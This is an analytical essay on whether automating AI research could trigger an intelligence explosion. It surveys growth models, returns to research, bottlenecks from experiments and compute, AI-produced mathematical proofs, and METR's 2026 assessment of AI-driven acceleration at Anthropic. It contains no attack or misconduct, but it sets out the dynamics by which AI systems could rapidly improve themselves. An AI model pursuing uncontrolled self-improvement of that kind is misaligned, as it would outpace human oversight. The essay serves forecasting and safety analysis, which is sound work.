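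Weather may be even harder to predict, because errors in small features such as clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this could limit how far ahead weather can be forecast, however precise the measurements. If successive improvements in measurement extended forecasts by four days, then two, then one, and so on, the total gain would never exceed eight days. Common estimates of the actual limit for day-to-day weather are about two weeks.

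Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts argued in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that chaos theory proves some predictions have ceilings no intelligence can exceed. One of his examples is pinball. If each bounce multiplies an error by five, an error the width of an atom grows to more than two centimetres after 12 bounces. Nobody could measure the ball precisely enough to predict many more bounces.

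A good pinball player doesn't need to predict the ball's whole path, because she can watch the ball and use the flippers. In The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, the management scholar Gautam Mukunda makes a similar point about the Wright brothers. As bicycle mechanics, they knew that an unstable machine stays upright if the rider constantly corrects it, and they built their aeroplane on that principle. Chaos therefore limits what a superintelligence could foresee more than what it could control. But control requires constant new observations and a way to act on them, and a weather forecaster, unlike a rider, has no way to change the weather.

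The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument to human affairs. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, they say that many tasks have a high "irreducible error", which nobody could avoid, and that people are already close to this limit. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections.

Suppose the best possible forecast, given everything anyone could find out, is that a government has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election. Forecasters usually measure error by squaring the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The average error is 0.21 for a perfect forecaster, who says 70 per cent, and 0.22 for someone who says 60 per cent, so the perfect forecaster is only slightly better.

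The claim that people are near the limit is the weak point, because we can't tell from past performance where the limit is. Weather forecasts gained roughly a day of useful range per decade for about 40 years, as satellites supplied more data and computers grew faster. A forecaster in 1980 could easily have thought the remaining error was irreducible. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about elections is at least easy to test.

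Heylighen makes the most general claim. He says more compute greatly improves theorem proving, coding and chess, but brings diminishing returns in open, complex systems such as societies, markets and the weather, because reliable information is limited. For example, crime statistics can show where burglaries are likely but not who will commit one tonight, since nobody records what everyone is feeling and doing. He also argues that an AI can't learn more about the outside world by working on itself.

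The last point is true, but a better AI could get more from its next observation, as the better experimenter did with her ten mixtures. Weather is also an awkward example, since Mukunda lists forecasting among the fields that AI has already changed. Forecasters have decades of records and can compare each forecast with what happened a few days later. AI can bring forecasts closer to the limit set by chaos without moving that limit. How much AI helps with a complex system seems to depend heavily on how quickly and clearly the AI's mistakes show up.

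### Where machines can check answers at once

A verifiable domain is a field in which a machine can check answers quickly and reliably, such as formal proof or much of coding. Even a poor guesser can succeed there by trying many times. If each attempt has one chance in 1,000 of being right, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95 per cent chance of including a right answer. At one second per check, the whole search takes 50 minutes. This method is impractical when each check requires a ten-year trial.

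Mathematics also needs no new observations, because a proof follows from axioms that mathematicians already have. AI made great progress in mathematics in 2026. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, and in October it released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Other results concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

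| Claim | Source and date | State of checking by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes: a fluid can reach infinite speed if an outside force acts on it | OpenAI, 8 September | Formal proof published, but it differs from the written one; people have not fully verified it |
| Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, is consistent | OpenAI, 26 October | Five physicists whom OpenAI convened accept the formal proof |
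| Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude, 20 November | Specialists have certified the formal proof |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, 20 November | The authors released it without a data file needed for a key step |

These formal proofs are written in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read, but specialists certified it within a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement, and several proof checkers accepted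 the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that some of these checkers are written in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

The Navier–Stokes proof shows how translating a proof into Lean can go wrong. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that another model took only 17 more hours to put the proof into Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

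The Clay Institute's rules allow an outside force, and on 11 September the institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled". But Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that a solution must be in print for at least two years and win general acceptance before the institute will consider a prize. In early December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* relayed a BBC report that people had not yet verified the proof as confidently as the one for the Riemann hypothesis.

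These results came sooner than many experts expected. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The results also show how much a field can gain from thought alone. The Yang–Mills proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the problem's official statement, is quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* as saying that "ten Balabans" would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He doesn't expect it to change how physicists work, because their experiments had already given them good reason to trust the theory.

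### Where the answer takes years

Drug development is very different. In a 2021 report on trials from 2011 to 2020, the trade group BIO and its partners found that only 7.9 per cent of drugs that entered human trials won approval, and that the process took 10.5 years on average. Drugs were most likely to fail in the second of three phases, which is the first serious test of whether they work. Mukunda expects AI to raise the success rate but not to remove the long wait.

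An early example fits his view. Around 2020, the company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a fatal lung disease and design a drug for it in about 18 months, which often takes several years. The company did not publish results until 2025 from a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The results were promising, but the drug still needed larger trials.

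Better drugs would allow smaller trials. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well can be tested on a quarter as many patients. Researchers could also run many trials at once, learning about 1,000 drugs in the time they now take to learn about one. But measuring a five-year survival rate would still take at least five years.

Doctors can save time by measuring something that changes sooner, such as tumour size, but an early sign may not predict what patients care about. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these often precede sudden death. When researchers later counted deaths in a large trial, patients on two of the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those on a placebo.

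A sufficiently accurate model of the body would weaken Kelly's objection, because an AI could run thousands of simulated trials overnight and researchers would have to validate the model only once for each kind of question. But building that model raises the same problem, because researchers don't yet know all the mechanisms it would need, and it can't show the effect of a mechanism that nobody has put into it. So in medicine, Kelly and Mukunda are right that intelligence can't remove the wait, although it could make each year of waiting much more productive.

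### Is AI research more like mathematics or medicine?

Good's intelligence explosion requires only that machines get better at designing machines, so the length of a cancer trial matters little to it. The argument that progress needs new observations rules out such an explosion only if AI research also depends on slow observations.

Dwarkesh Patel thinks that it doesn't. In passages quoted by Noahpinion, he argues that AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever developers could check its answers and let it practise thousands of times. He says AI research has the same verifiable properties. Progress there, as in mathematics, comes largely from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it works ten times as fast and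 never stops. (Ten times the speed for 168 hours instead of 40 gives 42.)

Much of AI research fits this description. A program can measure how fast a piece of code runs, or how much compute a small model needs to reach a given loss, without waiting for anything to grow or age. Faster chips also shorten these experiments, though they can't shorten a trial in patients.

But the measurements are less decisive than a proof checker. Two training runs with the same recipe give slightly different results. Suppose scores on a benchmark typically vary by 0.5 points between runs, and a new idea raises them by 0.2. A researcher would need about 100 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement with a standard test. If an automated researcher tried 10,000 worthless ideas and kept those that passed this test at the 5 per cent level, it would keep about 500. Lean would accept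 none of 10,000 invalid proofs, barring a bug. Repeating the tests would remove most of the false discoveries but would take more compute.

Small experiments are only a proxy for how a large model will perform. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and the formulas that predict a large model's loss become less reliable the further developers extrapolate. Even an accurate measurement can mislead, because a model that performs slightly worse after pre-training may perform better after fine-tuning.

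Choosing what to measure also takes judgement. The Riemann hypothesis had an agreed formal statement before the proof existed, but nobody has written one for "more intelligent". Heylighen cites an early test by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in which AI agents worked on open-ended questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and newer models may do better, but the results suggest that in mid-2026 the judgement was harder to automate than the engineering.

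According to *Understanding AI*, proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical work that improves AI models, but the ability to prove it may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

Patel is probably right about the large part of AI research where results can be scored reliably, such as making code faster or training cheaper. Progress there could become very fast, and Kelly's argument doesn't rule that out. Patel's argument is weaker where researchers have to decide which direction to pursue, or whether a gain on a test is a gain in general ability. The best evidence on these questions often comes from training a much larger model and seeing what it can do. That takes weeks or months, which is longer than checking a proof but far shorter than testing a drug.

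## How would these limits change the speed of a takeoff?

How far a wait of weeks or months would slow a takeoff depends on the other limits, especially on how much harder each gain is to find than the last. Growth equations are a convenient way to combine them. The simplest treats a machine's intelligence as a number, I, and lets its rate of improvement depend only on I:

dI/dt = I^k.

If I starts at 1, then I = (1 + t/2)² when k = 0.5 and I = e^t when k = 1. When k = 2, I = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

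In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten proposed a model with much slower growth on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence grows over time t like t × log t, which is barely faster than a straight line.

| Rate of improvement | I at t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
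| 1 + ln I (Felten's case) | 1.62 | 2.29 | 35 | 620 |
| I^0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 36 | 2,601 |
| I | 1.65 | 2.46 | 22,026 | 2.7 × 10^43 |
| I² | 2.00 | 10 | infinite at t = 1 | – |

(The table adds 1 to the logarithm because ln 1 is zero, so the machine would otherwise never start improving.)

Diminishing returns alone don't rule out acceleration. With k = 0.5, a machine has to become four times as intelligent to improve twice as fast, yet its rate of improvement rises from 1 at the start to 6 at t = 10. Its percentage growth falls over the same period, from 100 to 17 per cent per unit of time. Percentage growth rises only if k is above 1.

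Felten's evidence came from chess, where the ratings of the best programs rose along nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially. He found it very plausible that designing machines works the same way, though he said nobody could know for sure.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the Elo scale used to rate chess programs is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points every decade multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten every decade, which is exponential growth. If a machine's rating grew like t × log t, its odds would grow faster than exponentially. Ord also shows that if a quantity becomes infinite at some moment, so does its logarithm. Felten's equation therefore rules out a mathematical singularity on either scale, but it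 doesn't settle whether a takeoff would be fast. Chess programs also don't design their successors, so their ratings can't show how much a better designer speeds up design.

### When does each doubling come sooner?

Most recent models avoid the problem of scale by measuring software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a developer gets from a fixed amount of hardware. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and after two months it has found enough improvements for the same chips to run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes three papers, 50 per cent more work than the first. Two researchers finish it in a month and a half, so the doublings speed up even though each is harder than the last. If the next doubling took six papers, it would take three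 months and progress would slow down.

The returns to research, r, make this general. For each doubling of cumulative research input, software efficiency doubles r times, so efficiency is proportional to the rth power of all the research done so far. Cumulative research then has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for efficiency to double once, and the research needed for each new doubling grows by the same factor. But each doubling also lets the same hardware run twice as many researchers. Each doubling therefore takes

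2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. In terms of the first equation, k = 2 − 1/r. If r is 2, each doubling needs 41 per cent more research than the last but takes only 71 per cent as long. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, which amounts to growth in a straight line.

The table shows how long a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) would take for two starting speeds.

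| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings, if the first takes a month | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 3.3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 | As long as the last | 10 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 4.5 years | 53 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | 85 years | about 1,000 years |

Whether r is above or below 1 determines whether the loop sustains itself or dies out, but not how fast a takeoff would be. A takeoff with r = 2 would still last years if it started slowly. With r = 0.7 and a fast start, progress would slow from the beginning, yet software would become about 30 times as efficient within the first ten months.

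The starting speed therefore matters a great deal. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guess that full automation of AI research could cut this to a month or two. They reason that the hardware used to train a model can afterwards run a huge number of copies of it, perhaps equivalent to millions of top researchers. The evidence on teams of agents counts against this guess. If a hundred times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, the first doubling takes three months instead of one or two.

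A single improvement isn't enough to start a runaway takeoff. The LessWrong post *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares it to someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys one bond that pays $500 a year. He now earns slightly more, but his income keeps growing only if he keeps reinvesting. Similarly, an AI tool that makes its developers 10 per cent faster lets them finish the next model a little sooner. A runaway would require each model to provide a further gain large enough to produce the next one.

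### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil with an argument they called the complexity brake. They argued that as scientists understand a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step takes longer. Allen and Greaves thought that human-level software would require a detailed understanding of the brain, and that this effect would slow progress especially strongly there.

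Kurzweil replied that the genome compresses to only about 50 million bytes, so the brain's basic design must be far simpler than its wiring suggests. A better reply is that developers have since trained capable language models without first working out how the brain produces language. This removes Allen's main example, but his general point stands, because later discoveries in AI research could still be harder than earlier ones.

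Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured the effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s. The economists also found that research productivity had declined in farming and medicine, and estimated that it halves about every 13 years across the American economy.

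The chip figures that critics often cite against an intelligence explosion don't show that r is low. In the roughly four decades that Bloom's team studied, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. Research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, so r was roughly 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates, of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips, though they warn that these may be too high. Hardware progress didn't become explosive, because better chips did not supply more chip designers. Companies had to hire them with money from growing sales.

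The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis is a strong claim that needs strong evidence, and that its supporters have offered little. He also argued that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and that exponential growth in hardware has brought only roughly linear gains in fields such as chess and weather forecasting.

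The argument about linear gains depends on the scale, as Felten's does, and Bloom's data show that harder ideas need not stop a feedback loop. Thorstad has a stronger argument when he stresses how long the acceleration would have to last. The available estimates of r cover a limited range, and r can't stay above 1 forever. The LessWrong post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* observes that every feedback loop eventually meets a limiting factor, as when an invasive species has filled all the available territory. Eth and Davidson agree that r must fall to zero at the physical limits of what fixed hardware can do, but they see no reason to think these limits lie just above human ability. A fast takeoff would also need much less than Thorstad's target, since ten doublings within a year would qualify even if progress then stopped.

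Direct estimates of r for AI software are near or above 1. Eth and Davidson report Epoch AI's central estimates for several fields: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for learning from limited data in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson raise the overall figure to between 1 and 4 because these estimates leave out new abilities and improvements made after training.

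They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made all these past discoveries while their supply of compute was growing, a point critics should agree with. More compute allowed more experiments, and each new scale of hardware may have brought its own easy discoveries. A software explosion on fixed hardware would have neither advantage.

### What if some steps can't be made faster?

Suppose research teams spend 20 per cent of their time waiting for data or experiments that AI can't speed up. Making everything else ten times as fast gives an overall speed-up of

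1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6,

and even infinitely fast thought gives no more than 5.

A limit of 5 still leaves room for a fast takeoff. After the first few doublings, the pace depends on whether the wait stays the same or grows. In the fastest case in the last table, r = 2 and the first doubling takes one month. If a fifth of that month is waiting and each doubling requires one round of experiments, the wait stays at six days. But if harder problems need more experiments, and all of them queue for the same chips, the wait grows by 41 per cent with each doubling, as the research does.

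| Waiting time | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 months | 3 days |
| Six days for every doubling | 4.6 months | 2.1 months |
| Six days at first, then growing with the research needed | 17.6 months | 40 years |

A constant wait turns the explosion into exponential growth, with a doubling about every six days. A growing wait eventually stops the takeoff, even though r is 2 in every row.

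Training time raises the same issue, because a large model takes months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut a training run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for a bigger model. If developers could repeat this indefinitely, training time would shrink towards zero.

Ord thinks this unlikely. He calls the time needed to go once round the feedback loop the generation time, and proves that growth can become infinite only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough, however much each machine improves on the last. If n trips round the loop take 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n years, the total grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many trips are complete. If the first trip takes a year and each later trip takes half as long as the one before, infinitely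 many trips are complete after two years.

An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Better pre-training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making method could take decades. He therefore expects growth to accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle into faster exponential growth once each round of improvement stops getting shorter, and finally level off.

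This is a good argument against a literal singularity, but it doesn't show that growth would be slow. In the equation with k = 2, if the machine can build a successor only ten times per unit of time, I is only 6.1 at t = 1, where the smooth version is infinite. By t = 1.5 it has passed 16,000. Ord himself says that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

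### Can thinking replace experiments?

Compute for experiments is the most disputed bottleneck. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. The table uses a standard economic formula in which research depends equally on thought and on compute for experiments. It shows what happens to research output if AI supplies much more thought while compute stays fixed.

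| σ | 100 times as much thought | Unlimited thought |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times the output | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no gain | no gain |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the staff and compute of leading AI companies, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. Thought and compute replaced each other easily in the version that counted all research compute alike, but thought could hardly replace compute in the version that assumed useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the evidence is mixed. On the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but nobody knows whether they do.

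This assumption affects how many more experiments a company can run when its software improves. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 experiments a month, and its software then becomes twice as efficient. If each experiment only has to reach a fixed level of ability, it now needs half as much compute, and the company can run 200 a month. If each experiment has to use 1 per cent of the compute of the largest training run, and the company keeps its training runs the same size to get a better model, the company can still run only 100.

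Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the problem. AI researchers could find bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on methods that don't require large training runs. They could also extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. The GPT-4 example supports extrapolating properties that follow a smooth trend, such as loss, but it is weaker evidence that small experiments can identify ideas whose benefit appears only at large scale.

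Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Transformer that the need for data would slow an intelligence explosion at the start, because AI has to master AI research first. That includes designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects, running enormous computer clusters and producing chips. Much of the relevant knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has yet done, so AI can't get it from existing data, even with more efficient learning.

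Reed imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera, describing their work aloud and answering the AI's questions. Even then, he suspects that collecting enough data would take months, that the first attempt would fail, and that developers would need more time to learn how to use such data. He thinks such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

Davidson replies that an AI able to master many digital skills quickly would probably have a general way of learning, and would need only a few human examples to show that this method worked elsewhere. Reed's chip factory is a poor example against a software explosion, which by definition needs no new chips. His point about judgement in research is better, since a company can't quickly generate ten years of experience in choosing projects. But an AI could speed up research without matching people at every part of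 it, and most of the work would itself produce data. Reed's argument makes a takeoff within a few months less likely, but doesn't show that one would take decades.

### Why do the estimates differ?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to quantify the uncertainty. He objects to the usual models' assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

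He shows that an explosion on fixed hardware needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks, so each gets less. Each condition has its own version of r, and both have to exceed 1.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of its growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before. These estimates give a return of 3.45, well above 1.

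The efficiency condition is much closer. By his estimate, AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year, and research staff at leading companies grows about 2.4 times as large. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07.

Tadepalli then drew values for all his inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. In another 37 per cent, only efficiency improved too slowly. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, since the data are noisy and describe past AI development.

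The figure also includes both weak and strong explosions. At r = 1.07, each doubling takes about 96 per cent as long as the last, so even after a thousandfold improvement the doublings come only about 1.6 times as fast as at the start. For a long time nobody could tell such an explosion from ordinary exponential growth. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, and including either could only make the conditions harder to meet.

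Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) modelled hardware research as well as software research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, they found that an explosion is possible in principle even if some tasks resist automation, provided that automation advances fast enough in both fields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, derives the condition under which AI alone could keep accelerating progress, without any growth in human labour or training compute. The condition depends on a few elasticities, which measure how strongly each part of the process responds to the others. The paper notes that full automation is not sufficient, although some writers assume it is.

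The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful about an explosion. According to Noahpinion's summary of their work, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. It doesn't rule one out, because r can be above 1 even when ideas are getting harder to find, as the history of chips shows.

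Naam is the most sceptical. In September 2026 he calculated that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts this would lead to a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough.

| Source | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | AI does all AI research on fixed hardware; r is between about 0.5 and 2 | An explosion is fairly likely, but far from certain |
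| Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek | Automation advances in both software and hardware research | An explosion is possible if automation is fast enough |
| Ord | Every trip round the loop takes some minimum time | Very fast growth is possible; infinite growth is unlikely |
| Tadepalli | Capability and efficiency must both improve; experiments need no extra compute | Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulations |
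| Cunningham and colleagues | Human labour and training compute stay fixed | Acceleration depends on measurable elasticities |
| Garicano and Imas | Progress depends on research spending | Ideas are probably getting harder to find, so an explosion is less likely |
| Naam | Returns diminish at every step, as in current data | The loop is 5 to 10 times too weak |

Most of the disagreement is over the values of a few numbers. In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of efficiency progress matters most. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all his other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. An explosion occurred in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, but in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, and his preferred one comes from the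 falling prices of a small set of open models on a single science test.

The benefit of extra researchers is also uncertain. In Tadepalli's model, the efficiency version of r is

r = λη/β,

where λ measures how much parallel research helps, η how strongly better technology raises efficiency, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is 0.2, only 15 per cent faster. A fivefold fall in λ cuts r to a fifth. Estimates of r from past data already include the duplicated work of human researchers, whose number grew by a factor of two or three each year. They may not apply to a sudden jump to millions of AI researchers. If λ for AI research turns out to be as low as the results on teams of agents in Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* suggest, his verdict is closer to the truth than Eth and Davidson's.

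Tadepalli does not include compute for experiments among his inputs, so his 45 per cent does not reflect it. It may matter even more than efficiency, because two forecasters who both put r at 2 could still disagree about whether the second thousandfold improvement would take two months or 40 years.

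## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The inputs to growth models come from decades when people did nearly all AI research. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR published a direct measurement from Anthropic, where AI now does much of the work. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company studying whether its AI models were improving faster than before and whether AI was the reason.

### METR's study of Anthropic

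METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on access that no outside group had been given before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

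The main result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all its evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

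The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only one way of analysing the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would hardly count as an acceleration. The estimate was 1.4 when the team included models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested two possible explanations for this drop. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

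The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic published an estimate of about 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and newer internal models raised it to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Zvi grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably describe a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace.

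METR says its estimate may be too high, partly because AECI mostly measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, where one would expect AI to improve fastest. Another reason it lists is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the estimate could also be too low, since some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become.

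METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI has added 0.8 times the old pace. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be. That is a large effect, but the figure depends on METR's guess, and Anthropic has kept most of the grounds for that guess secret.

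Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR admits that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a reply in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

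METR's finding about bottlenecks bears most directly on the critics' fourth premise. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. A year is also a short period for judging bottlenecks. If experiments take longer as problems get harder, the delays can barely slow the first few doublings and still nearly halt later ones.

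### How much faster do researchers work?

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In March 2026, the median employee in a company survey claimed to produce four times as much with AI. By October, users of the best internal model reported producing about 12 times as much on average in informal Slack polls. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

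According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because one person's gain does not equal the company's gain. Anthropic's earlier surveys had drawn similar complaints. In a review published in May, METR (2026) criticised one for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what questions were in the March survey and how long people had spent answering them.

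People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The trial used much weaker models, and some of the programmers were new to working with AI, so the error may well be smaller at Anthropic.

METR's Thomas Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from output. Anthropic had said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In Kwa's *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), a researcher's total output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking and designing experiments. If coding used to take half her time and nothing else has become faster, a standard economic formula puts her total output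 at

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

times its old level. The result barely changes if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. Kwa also rules out the extreme case in which the other work is a rigid bottleneck. A researcher in that position could at best double her useful output, so she would have no reason to write more than twice as much code.

The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, as Kwa roughly estimates from the 2025 trial, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold. With that adjustment, a version of his model that separates important code from routine code makes researchers only 1.8 to 2.1 times as productive, compared with his central estimate of about 2.5 in July. Researchers may also be writing programs that they wouldn't have thought worth writing by hand.

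A researcher who works 2.8 times as fast doesn't make the company progress 2.8 times as fast, because research also needs compute. Kwa borrows a formula in which the speed-up in labour counts with a power of 0.55. His 2.8 then becomes

2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

for research as a whole, and doubling the pace of research would take a speed-up in labour of about 3.5.

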